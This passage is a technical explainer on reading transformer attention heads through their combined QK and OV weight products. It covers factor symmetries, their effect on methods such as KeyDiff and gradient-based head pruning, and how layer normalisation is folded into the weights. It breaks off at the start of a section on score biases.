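# Combining query, key, output and value weights to read transformer attention heads

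## From four matrices to two products in an attention head

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network in which attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. Each head has four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output. In the standard design, these matrices act only in pairs, query with key and output with value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer what a trained network computes, therefore often multiply each pair into a single matrix and study the two products instead of the four originals.

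### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector of length $d_\text{model}$. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation model with $d_\text{model} = 512$. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which interpretability researchers often test their methods, has $d_\text{model} = 768$.

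The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a modern transformer, each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the vector by one of its matrices, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns each token's vector into logits, one number for every vocabulary entry, and the model converts these into probabilities for the next token.

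Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, eight in the original transformer and twelve in GPT-2 small.

The usual description of the layer hides how independent the heads are. Vaswani and colleagues stack the result vectors of all the heads end to end and multiply the long vector by one large output matrix. But that large matrix splits into blocks, one for each head:

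$$
\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix}
= W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \cdots
$$

Here $r^1$ is the result vector of head 1 and $W_O^1$ is its block. Each head therefore has its own output matrix, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The sum is better for analysis because it lets one study a single head separately from the rest of the layer.

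### Queries and keys

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$, as a column. A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream, each of length $d_\text{head}$, often 64 or 128:

$$
q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .
$$

These are the query, the key and the value. Each of the three matrices has shape $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{model}$. The query belongs to the destination, the position that receives information. Keys and values belong to the sources, the positions that information may come from. The dot product $q_i^\top k_j$ is the attention score of source $j$ for destination $i$.

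The head divides each score by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and divides each by their total. The outcome is a set of positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one over the sources:

$$
A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_\text{head}}\right)}{\sum_{m} \exp\left(q_i^\top k_m / \sqrt{d_\text{head}}\right)} .
$$

The full table of weights is called the attention pattern. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

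Vaswani and colleagues gave a statistical reason for the square root. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_\text{head}$. Longer vectors therefore tend to produce larger scores, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ brings the variance back to 1.

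Now substitute the definitions of query and key into the score. Transposing a product reverses the order of its factors, so

$$
q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j .
$$

The query and key matrices combine exactly into one matrix, the QK product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Multiplying a $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ matrix by a $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{model}$ matrix gives a $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{model}$ matrix. Elhage and colleagues leave the constant $1/\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ out of their formula, while *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) keeps it inside the softmax but outside the matrix. The constant rescales every score equally, so it does not affect which directions the product pairs up, but computing the actual attention weights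 requires it.

### A head small enough to work by hand

Take a head with $d_\text{model} = 3$ and $d_\text{head} = 2$:

$$
W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

Let the destination be $x = (1,1,0)$ and the source be $y = (1,0,1)$. The separate matrices give the query $W_Q x = (1,1)$ and the key $W_K y = (1,0)$, whose dot product is 1. The merged matrix gives $x^\top W_{QK} = (1,2,0)$, whose dot product with $y$ is also 1.

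Multiplied out for any pair of vectors, the score of this head is

$$
x^\top W_{QK}\, y = (x_1 + x_3)\,y_1 + 2\,x_2 y_2 ,
$$

where the subscripts now number the coordinates of a vector. The formula makes plain some things that are harder to see in the separate matrices. The third coordinate of the source never matters. The first and third coordinates of the destination matter only through their sum. Each entry of $W_{QK}$ is the amount that one destination coordinate, multiplied by one source coordinate, adds to the score.

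The two sides are not interchangeable either. With $(1,0,1)$ as destination and $(1,1,0)$ as source, the score is 2 instead of 1.

### Four terms from linear algebra

A **bilinear form** takes two vectors and returns a number, and doubling either vector doubles that number. The expression $x^\top W_{QK}\, y$ is a bilinear form in $x$ and $y$.

The **rank** of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. The rank of $W_{QK}$ cannot exceed $d_\text{head}$, because $W_K$ first reduces every source vector to $d_\text{head}$ numbers and $W_Q^\top$ cannot recover the information lost in that step. The example has three rows, but the first and third are equal, and its rank is 2. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists the dimensions of each head's factors in GPT-2 small as $768 \times 64$ or $64 \times 768$. The QK product therefore has 589,824 entries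 but a rank of at most 64, and its two factors together hold only 98,304 numbers.

If a square matrix sends a nonzero vector to a multiple of itself, the multiplier is an **eigenvalue** of the matrix. The example matrix sends $(0,1,0)$ to $(0,2,0)$, so 2 is an eigenvalue. Eigenvalues can be complex or negative, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector's direction.

**Singular values** measure how much a matrix stretches vectors, even when it changes their direction. Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the non-negative stretch factors along those input directions. The example matrix sends $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,0,1)$, a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$, and $\sqrt{2}$ is one of its singular values.

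Fewer directions than the rank bound allows may carry most of a trained head's strength. Wang remarks that all $d_\text{head}$ singular values are generally nonzero after training, though effective ranks are often far smaller. In *Multi-Head Attention*, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) studied BERT-base, an early language model with twelve heads of dimension 64 in each layer. They did not find single heads to be low-rank on average. But when they joined the query and key matrices of all the heads in a layer, about a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the joint product's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). This suggests that heads in the same layer use many of the same directions.

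### Values and outputs

The other half of the head starts from the weights $A_{ij}$ and produces a vector to add to the stream. The head averages the value vectors with those weights and multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O$, of shape $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$. The weights are plain numbers and $W_O$ is linear, so it can move inside the sum:

$$
h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .
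$$

The OV product is $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Like the QK product, it is $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{model}$ with rank at most $d_\text{head}$, so the head can use at most $d_\text{head}$ directions of the source's vector and add to at most $d_\text{head}$ directions of the destination's. In the attention tutorial series *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick (2025) suggests calling $W_{OV} x_j$ the "message" of token $j$. This is the vector that position $j$ contributes, before weighting, to any position that attends to it.

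With the vectors for all positions side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, the whole head comes to

$$
H(X) = W_{OV}\, X A^\top, \qquad A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{X^\top W_{QK} X}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}\right),
$$

with the softmax taken along each row. Queries, keys and values have dropped out. In a passage that McCormick quotes, Elhage and colleagues describe them as intermediate results in the computation of the two low-rank matrices. Nor does the formula depend on the tokens being words. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) gives an equivalent expression for the heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, where the positions hold patches of an image.

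The two products have the same shape, but they are different kinds of object. $W_{OV}$ maps a vector in the stream to another vector in the stream, so its input and output can be meaningfully compared. $W_{QK}$ is a bilinear form with a destination side and a source side. Wang treats this as a difference of type, and so analyses $W_{QK}$ by its singular values and $W_{OV}$ by its eigenvalues.

This account leaves out biases, the normalisation that real models apply before each layer, and rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Biases and most of the normalisation can be handled by adjusting the weights beforehand. RoPE is harder to handle because it puts a position-dependent rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$.

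### Where the idea comes from

Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, presented the two products as a tool for interpretability in December 2021. They wrote that earlier papers had noted many of their observations, implicitly or explicitly, and saw their contribution as applying this kind of thinking to reverse engineering. Cordonnier and colleagues had already compared heads by their query-key products in 2020, because two heads can compute identical scores from query matrices that look unrelated. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still introduces attention heads using a QK unit and an OV unit.

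Some authors call the multiplication "merging" the matrices. Averaging the weights of several trained models is also called merging, but it is a different operation.

Nobody runs a model in the merged form, which Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient". McCormick calculates that with $d_\text{model} = 4{,}096$ and $d_\text{head} = 128$, the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, multiplying one token's vector by $W_{OV}$ takes about 16 million multiply-and-add operations, while multiplying by $W_V$ and then by $W_O$ takes about 1 million. Merging would also use more memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid computing them again, and the merged counterparts of those vectors would have 4,096 entries each instead of 128. The separate factors also limit the rank of each product to 128 during training. Training $W_{QK}$ as a free $4{,}096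 \times 4{,}096$ matrix would remove that limit and produce a different, much larger model.

### Why the two products can be read separately

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the two products can be studied separately, even though a head uses both on every token. Suppose we run the model on a text and record every head's attention pattern, then run it on the same text again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The queries and keys play no part in the second run. Each head takes a weighted sum with fixed weights and multiplies by $W_{OV}$, which is a linear operation. In a model that has only attention layers, with normalisation set aside, the attention patterns are the only source of nonlinearity, so fixing them makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

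The small head shows the separation at work. Suppose the destination $(1,1,0)$ can attend to itself and to the earlier token $(1,0,1)$. Its score with itself is 3 and its score with the earlier token is 1. After division by $\sqrt{2}$, the softmax gives weights of about 0.80 and 0.20. The output is then

$$
0.80\, W_{OV}\begin{bmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{bmatrix} + 0.20\, W_{OV}\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}
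= W_{OV}\begin{bmatrix}1\\0.80\\0.20\end{bmatrix},
$$

whatever $W_{OV}$ may be. The QK product fixed the mixture on the right without any reference to the OV product. A different $W_{OV}$ would turn the same mixture into a different output, and it would leave the weights alone.

Given the vectors that enter a single head, this separation is exact in any standard transformer, with or without MLP layers. The stronger claim, that the whole model becomes linear once the attention patterns are frozen, requires a model with only attention layers, because MLP layers are nonlinear. It also applies to only one text at a time, because the patterns change with the text.

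Reading the two products separately has limits, even within one head. $W_{QK}$ gives scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. The earlier token in the example got a weight of 0.20 against a score of 3, and would have got 0.50 against a score of 1. $W_{OV}$ gives only what the head would write if it attended to a given source, so a striking entry has no effect on the model's behaviour if the head never attends to the tokens concerned.

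In a model with several layers, the vectors that a later head multiplies by its $W_{QK}$ contain what earlier heads wrote through their OV products, so the later head's attention pattern depends on those products. Freezing the patterns leaves out this dependence, and an account of where a later head attends has to include it.

### Row vectors and column vectors

The formulas above treat the residual-stream vector as a column, with matrices multiplying from the left. Vaswani and colleagues treated it as a row, with matrices multiplying from the right, as does much software, including TransformerLens, a widely used library for interpretability work. Using rows reverses the order of the factors. Wang uses a third convention, with column vectors but all four matrices stored in the same tall shape.

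| Convention | Shape of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | Shape of $W_O$ | QK product | OV product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns (Elhage and colleagues) | $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{model}$ | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ | $W_Q^\top W_K$ | $W_O W_V$ |
| Columns, uniform storage (Wang) | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ | $W_Q W_K^\top$ | $W_O W_V^\top$ |
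| Rows (TransformerLens, *From Weights to Concepts*) | $d_\text{model} \times d_\text{head}$ | $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{model}$ | $W_Q W_K^\top$ | $W_V W_O$ |

For a given head, the QK product is the same matrix in every row of the table. The OV product in the last row is the transpose of the one in the rows above, so its input and output sides are swapped.

Mistakes here are easy to make and hard to notice because both products are square, so a transposed one still fits wherever the correct one would. In the example, transposing $W_{QK}$ changes the score of destination $(1,1,0)$ with source $(1,0,1)$ from 1 to 2 and raises the weight on that source from 0.20 to 0.33, with no error message. Wang guards against this by checking both products against TransformerLens's versions whenever the code loads a model.

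## Why only the products matter, and what that does not prove

The two products are enough to compute everything a head does. The separate matrices can change without affecting any output, as long as their products stay the same. This is the main reason to analyse the products instead of the factors.

### Changing the factors and keeping the head

Let $G$ be any invertible $d_\text{head} \times d_\text{head}$ matrix. Replace $W_Q$ by $G W_Q$, and replace $W_K$ by $G^{-\top} W_K$, where $G^{-\top}$ is the transposed inverse of $G$. The QK product stays the same:

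$$
(G W_Q)^\top (G^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top\, G^\top G^{-\top}\, W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .
$$

The score for every pair of tokens is therefore unchanged, and so is the attention pattern. If the model has query and key biases, they need the same multiplication as their matrices. For values and outputs, replacing $W_V$ by $N W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O N^{-1}$ leaves $W_O W_V$ unchanged for any invertible $N$ of the same size. Each head has its own $G$ and $N$, which can be chosen independently.

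In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) call a change of this kind a functional symmetry, meaning that it leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. This is a stricter condition than leaving only the training loss unchanged. Other authors borrow the word "gauge" from physics, where it refers to a redundancy in how a theory describes a system.

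The redundancy is a small share of the model. $G$ has $d_\text{head}^2$ entries, so in GPT-2 small each pair of factors has 4,096 redundant dimensions among its 98,304 numbers. With two pairs in each of 144 heads, the total is 1,179,648. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, also counts the freedom to rotate the whole residual stream and gets 1,473,409, about 1.3% of the model's parameters.

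With $G$ on one side and $G^{-\top}$ on the other, as in the derivation above, $W_Q^\top W_K$ is unchanged for any invertible $G$. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) also treats $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ as the quantities that survive, but it allows only rotations and reflections on the query-key side, because it multiplies queries and keys by the same matrix. The difference matters because rotations and reflections preserve the length of every key and the angle between any two keys. If these were the only freedom, those lengths and angles would be properties of the head.

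### One pair of keys at three different angles

The small head from the previous section has $W_K$ with rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0)$. The sources $(1, \tfrac12, 0)$ and $(1, -\tfrac12, 0)$ therefore have keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are orthogonal. The destination $(1,1,0)$ has the query $(1,1)$. Here is the same head with its original factors and with two other choices:

| | Original factors | $G = \text{diag}(10,\, 0.1)$ | $G = \text{diag}(0.1,\, 10)$ |
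|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $(1, 1)$ | $(10, 0.1)$ | $(0.1, 10)$ |
| First key | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.1, 10)$ | $(10, 0.1)$ |
| Second key | $(1, -1)$ | $(0.1, -10)$ | $(10, -0.1)$ |
| Length of each key | 1.41 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Cosine between the keys | 0 | −0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Scores | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

The two keys can be perpendicular, almost opposite or almost parallel, depending on factors that do not affect the head's behaviour. The head's function therefore does not determine whether two tokens have similar keys, how long a key is, or the value of any one query coordinate. A $G$ with nonzero off-diagonal entries would also mix the coordinates, so the function alone does not determine what the seventeenth query dimension encodes.

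*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no fixed way of measuring angles between keys avoids this problem. Suppose a bilinear form $b$ gave the same value for two keys whichever factors one used. Multiplying all keys by $c$ and all queries by $1/c$ is an allowed change, and it turns $b(k_1,k_2)$ into $c^2\, b(k_1,k_2)$. These are equal for every $c$ only if $b$ is zero.

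The scores stay the same however the product is factored, and so do differences between scores, $q^\top(k_1 - k_2)$. The subspace of the residual stream from which the head computes its keys also stays the same. In the small head, it consists of the first two coordinates. Angles become well defined if we agree on a standard way to factor the product, such as SVD, and measure them in those coordinates, but they then depend on the convention as well as on the head.

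### When equal functions imply equal products

Equal products give equal outputs. For the products to be the right objects of study, two attention layers that compute the same function should also have the same products. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) proves this under some conditions.

The proof starts from the result that heads with different QK products cannot cancel one another on all inputs. More precisely, if all the heads in a layer have different QK products and the layer's output is zero for every input of every length, then each head's OV product must be zero.

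If two layers compute the same function, their difference is a layer that contains the heads of both, with the outputs of the second layer's heads negated, and it always outputs zero. If a head in one layer had a QK product that no head in the other shared, its OV product would have to be zero. So as long as no OV product is zero, every head has a partner in the other layer with the same QK product, and the partners' OV products must also be equal. The heads can be in any order because the layer only adds them up. Any two ways of factoring a matrix of rank $d_\text{head}$ into two matrices with inner dimension $d_\text{head}$ differ by an invertible matrix, so the separate weights of matched heads differ only by a $G$ and an $N$ for each head.

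The theorem requires the heads within a layer to have different QK products. Two heads with the same QK product have the same attention pattern, so only the sum of their OV products affects the output, and one could move part of one OV product into the other without changing the output. The theorem also requires both products to have rank $d_\text{head}$, the most they can have. If the second row of $W_K$ in the small head were zero, the second row of $W_Q$ could hold any numbers without changing the QK product, and no single family of changes $G$ would connect all the possibilities. The conclusion about the factors therefore needs full rank, while the conclusion about the products needs only that no head has an OV product of zero.

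Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that these conditions hold for all weights except a set of measure zero. They also show that RoPE makes the query-key symmetry much smaller but leaves the value-output symmetry unchanged.

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, extend the converse to this design. All the heads in a group must use the same $G$ because they share a key matrix, and the same $N$ because they share a value matrix. The converse again requires that the matrices have full rank and that the QK products all differ. The result is local, meaning that it describes every equivalent setting of the weights near a given one. It therefore leaves out reordering the heads,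 which changes the weights in a single jump. It also covers ordinary attention, which is the case of one query head per group. The formula does not include RoPE, so it does not apply directly to models such as Llama 3 that use both RoPE and grouped-query attention.

Sharing a key matrix makes a few more facts about queries meaningful. If one head's query matrix is exactly twice that of another head in its group, it stays so under every allowed change. With separate key matrices, the two heads could be rescaled independently.

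All these theorems concern an attention layer that receives arbitrary vectors. For whole models the conclusion is weaker. François and Ravera separate the symmetry inside a head from a change of basis in the residual stream. If an orthogonal matrix $U$ rotates the stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes to match, then

$$
W_{QK} \;\to\; U\, W_{QK}\, U^\top, \qquad W_{OV} \;\to\; U\, W_{OV}\, U^\top .
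$$

If the embedding, unembedding and MLP weights are rotated as well, the model gives the same probabilities for every text. Van Nierop works out which rotations are possible in a model with layer normalisation. They must leave the all-ones vector fixed, and the same rotation must apply at every layer because the residual connections connect the layers. So two models can compute the same function while their products differ in nearly every entry. A single entry of a QK product, such as row 5, column 300, is therefore not a fact about the whole model's function, and neither is the cosine of two keys. The rotation does not change the products' singular values and eigenvalues, or the tables produced by multiplying the products out with the embedding and unembedding matrices.

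In a real model, a head also receives only some of the possible input vectors. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, so any part of a product that acts only on that mean has no effect on the output.

### Published methods that rely on the geometry of keys

On long texts, the cache of keys and values from earlier tokens can outgrow the available memory. KeyDiff, a 2025 method, saves space by discarding cached entries according to the cosine similarity of their keys within a head. Its supporting analyses also report the norms of queries and keys, the principal components of the key cache, and a determinant computed from the keys. Yao and colleagues point out that all of these measures depend on the choice of factors. They do not dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice, but they object to the explanation because two sets of weights that compute the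 same function can lead the rule to discard different tokens. This can happen even under RoPE, because the remaining freedom in choosing factors still allows some key coordinates to be stretched more than others.

They also construct a replacement that does not depend on the factors. Let $\Omega$ be the average of $q q^\top$ over the queries that actually occur, and write $\delta$ for the difference between two keys. The squared distance between the keys is then

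$$
\delta^\top \Omega\, \delta .
$$

This is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces the other. In the small head, suppose $\Omega$ is the identity. The keys $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ differ by $(0,2)$, so the squared distance is 4. After the change with $G = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$, the keys differ by $(0,20)$, but $\Omega$ has become $\text{diag}(100, 0.01)$, and $0.01 \times 400$ is again 4. If the queries are spread evenly in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, this distance ranks pairs of keys just as the cosine does. The argument against KeyDiff's explanation is algebraic, though, and does not show whether the new distance would be a better way to choose which tokens to discard.

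The paper finds the same dependence in two methods for comparing heads. The first multiplies one head's key matrix by another's and uses the singular values of the product to measure the angle between the subspaces the heads use. These values are reliable only if one first replaces each head's rows with perpendicular unit vectors. The second compares singular vectors inside the heads' own coordinates, using random unit vectors as the baseline. Stretching those coordinates unevenly changes both the comparison and the baseline. A third method, which compares the subspaces of the residual stream that heads read from, does not have this dependence.

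Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles between its keys are real properties of that set. But they say that such a property belongs to the weights together with the procedure that produced them. Anyone who wants to generalise from it has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do. I would add only that training need not choose evenly among equivalent factors, so key cosines might be fairly consistent from run to run. We would have to measure this, because it can't be derived from the algebra.

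### Pruning heads by their gradients

Engineers shrink models by removing the attention heads that seem to matter least, and one measure of how much a head matters is the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether such measures survive a change of factors. The tests used the simplest change, which multiplies a head's query matrix by a number $c$ and divides its key matrix by $c$. The gradient for the queries then shrinks by a factor of $c$ and the gradient for the keys grows by the same factor. If $a$ and $b$ are the squared gradient norms for the key and query matrices at the start, the head's combined score becomes

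$$
S(c)^2 = a\,c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.
$$

If neither gradient is zero, we can make this as large as we like by choosing a suitable $c$. Each head has its own $c$, so we can rank a model's heads in any order of importance without changing its predictions.

Kim ran 66 tests, each on one layer of a model trained on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In each test, Kim rescaled the heads, confirmed that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads again. In the median test, only one of the top three heads stayed in the top three. When Kim instead ranked the heads by the effect of removing them, the top three stayed the same in all 66 tests.

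In a further 14 tests, Kim removed the lowest-ranked 15% of heads across a whole model. The effect was largest in an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. Pruning by the original weights left an accuracy of 50.92%, about the level of guessing, while pruning by the rescaled weights left 94.84%. The factors produced by training gave the worse ranking here, so there is no special reason to trust them as a guide to which heads matter.

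That is the most extreme of the 14 results, and Kim chose the scales. Milder scales change the top three less. In 324 tests on another model, DistilBERT, the average overlap of the top three was 0.787 with mild scales and 0.512 with aggressive ones. Trained models also seem to be nearly balanced. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to equalise the norms of paired matrices. Larger imbalances can arise after training, because some quantisation tools, which store weights at lower precision, first shift scale from one part of a network to another without changing its function. If someone then prunes by gradient size, the ranking depends partly on the quantisation tool.

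The results apply to raw gradient norms, not to all gradient-based pruning. Multiplying a weight matrix's norm by its gradient's norm cancels the rescaling, and so does balancing the paired matrices before measuring. Kim also gives a score that stays the same under every invertible $G$. Balancing led to identical pruning choices in all 14 whole-model tests, but those choices could still harm accuracy, so a score that does not depend on the factors can be a poor guide to which heads a model needs.

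### What the symmetry leaves open

Tran and colleagues observe that randomly initialised weights generally meet the conditions of their theorem. An untrained head's function therefore determines its products just as firmly as a trained head's does, even though the untrained products contain nothing about language. The theorem rules out readings that depend on arbitrary factors, but it does not show that a person can make sense of the 589,824 numbers in each product of GPT-2 small.

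The cancellation result also does not show that a single head is the right unit to study. Tran and colleagues interpret it as showing, roughly, that each head has its own unique role, but the result is narrower. The theorem treats two heads as different even if their QK products differ only in the sixth decimal place, and it assigns each its own OV product. On ordinary text, the two heads would have nearly identical attention patterns, and only the sum of their OV products would noticeably affect the output, so a researcher who read either product alone could be badly misled. Several heads may also share a task while attending quite differently, and the theorem does not address that case. Cordonnier and colleagues found that heads in one layer use many of the same directions, which is a reason to take groups of heads seriously as units.

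Finally, the symmetry is exact only for exact arithmetic. With ordinary floating-point numbers the errors are tiny. In Kim's tests on models that generate text, the worst case was one layer of GPT-2 large, where rescaling changed 0.0492% of the predicted next tokens. Coarser rounding is another matter. Suppose a crude quantiser rounds each entry of a matrix to the nearest eighth of the matrix's largest entry. The original factors of the small head pass through unchanged, since their entries are all 0, 1 or 2. After the change with $G = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$, the factors are

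$$
G W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 10 & 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
G^{-\top} W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 20 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The rounding steps are now 1.25 and 2.5, so both entries of 0.1 become zero. Each remaining nonzero entry is then multiplied by a zero in the other matrix, so the rounded QK product is zero everywhere and the head would attend equally to all tokens. A quantiser with a separate scale for each row would avoid this failure, but its rounding errors would still depend on the factors.

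Optimisers work on the factors as well. With the same learning rate, a gradient step changes the product by a different amount when the factors have different scales, and Kim found that carrying over the internal state of AdamW, a standard optimiser, does not remove the difference. Two models that give identical answers can therefore give different answers after one more training step on the same data.

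## Preparing the weights and computing with the products

The matrices in a GPT-2 checkpoint need adjusting before their products are accurate, because GPT-2 normalises each residual-stream vector before passing it to a head and adds biases to the queries, keys, values and outputs. Folding means absorbing a fixed operation into a neighbouring matrix without changing the model's output.

### Folding layer normalisation

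GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ of length $d = d_\text{model}$, LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and adds a learned bias:

$$
\text{LN}(x) = D_\gamma\, \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta, \qquad
\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_a (x_a - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}.
$$

Here $D_\gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

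Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, because it only removes the component of $x$ along $\mathbf{1}$. The matrix $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ does the same thing, so the query becomes

$$
W_Q\,\text{LN}(x) + b_Q = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\underbrace{(W_Q D_\gamma C)}_{W_Q'}\, x \;+\; \underbrace{(W_Q\beta + b_Q)}_{b_Q'} .
$$

In code, this means multiplying each column of $W_Q$ by its gain and then subtracting from each row that row's mean. The order matters because $D_\gamma C$ and $C D_\gamma$ are different matrices. The new bias uses the original $W_Q$, since LayerNorm adds $\beta$ after applying the gain. Keys and values work the same way, and the products become

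$$
W_{QK}' = C D_\gamma\, W_{QK}\, D_\gamma C, \qquad W_{OV}' = W_{OV}\, D_\gamma C .
$$

The gains of the LayerNorm before an attention layer enter the QK product on both sides and the OV product only on the source side. The gains of the LayerNorm before an MLP layer go into the MLP's input weights, and those of the final LayerNorm go into the unembedding.

Only the division by $\sigma$ can't be folded into the weights, because $\sigma$ differs from token to token. Leaving biases aside, the score of source $j$ for destination $i$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}'\, x_j / (\sigma_i \sigma_j)$, before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$. The destination's $\sigma_i$ scales all its scores equally, so it changes how sharply attention concentrates but not how the sources rank, whereas the sources' $\sigma_j$ can change the ranking. On the OV side, the message from source $j$ is $W_{OV}'\, x_j / \sigma_j$.

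The small head from the earlier sections shows how much folding can change a product. Put a LayerNorm in front of it, with all gains 1 and no bias. Centring the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives

$$
W_{QK}' = \frac{1}{9}\begin{bmatrix} 4 & -5 & 1 \\ -8 & 10 & -2 \\ 4 & -5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

The rank has fallen from 2 to 1. The two rows of $W_Q$ add up to $(1,1,1)$, the direction that LayerNorm removes, so the two query coordinates are always opposite and one determines the other. For the destination $(1,1,0)$ and the source $(1,0,1)$, the folded product gives $-\tfrac{5}{9}$. Dividing by $\sigma = \sqrt{2}/3$ for each vector gives a score of $-2.5$. Normalising the vectors first and using the original matrices gives the same score. The unfolded product applied to the raw vectors gives 1, which has the wrong sign. Folding also changes the singular directions of a product, so it has to be done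 before analysing them.

No layer of a LayerNorm model uses the all-ones component of the residual stream, so one can also delete it from the embedding, $W_O$, and the MLP output weights and biases. This optional step replaces $W_{OV}'$ with $C W_{OV}'$, whose singular values exclude any output along the all-ones direction.

Many newer models, including Llama 3, use RMSNorm instead. It has no mean subtraction and no bias, and it divides by the root mean square of the entries:

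$$
\text{RMSNorm}(x) = D_\gamma\,\frac{x}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d} + \varepsilon}, \qquad W_Q' = W_Q D_\gamma .
$$

Centring the weights of a model that uses RMSNorm would damage it, because the all-ones component reaches its heads. With RMSNorm in front of the small head, the same pair of tokens scores 1.5, and centring would change this to about $-0.83$. The folding routine in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module therefore has separate switches for folding biases and centring weights, and both should be off for RMSNorm.

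Elhage and colleagues treat the remaining division as a variable weight on every path that runs through the layer. Paths through different sets of layers therefore carry different scalars, which makes their strengths hard to compare. In the first attention layer, one can sometimes avoid the scalar by normalising every token embedding in advance. Elhage and colleagues did this for one-layer models that keep position information out of the residual stream. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so its normalised vectors depend on position as well as the token.

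### Biases in the scores

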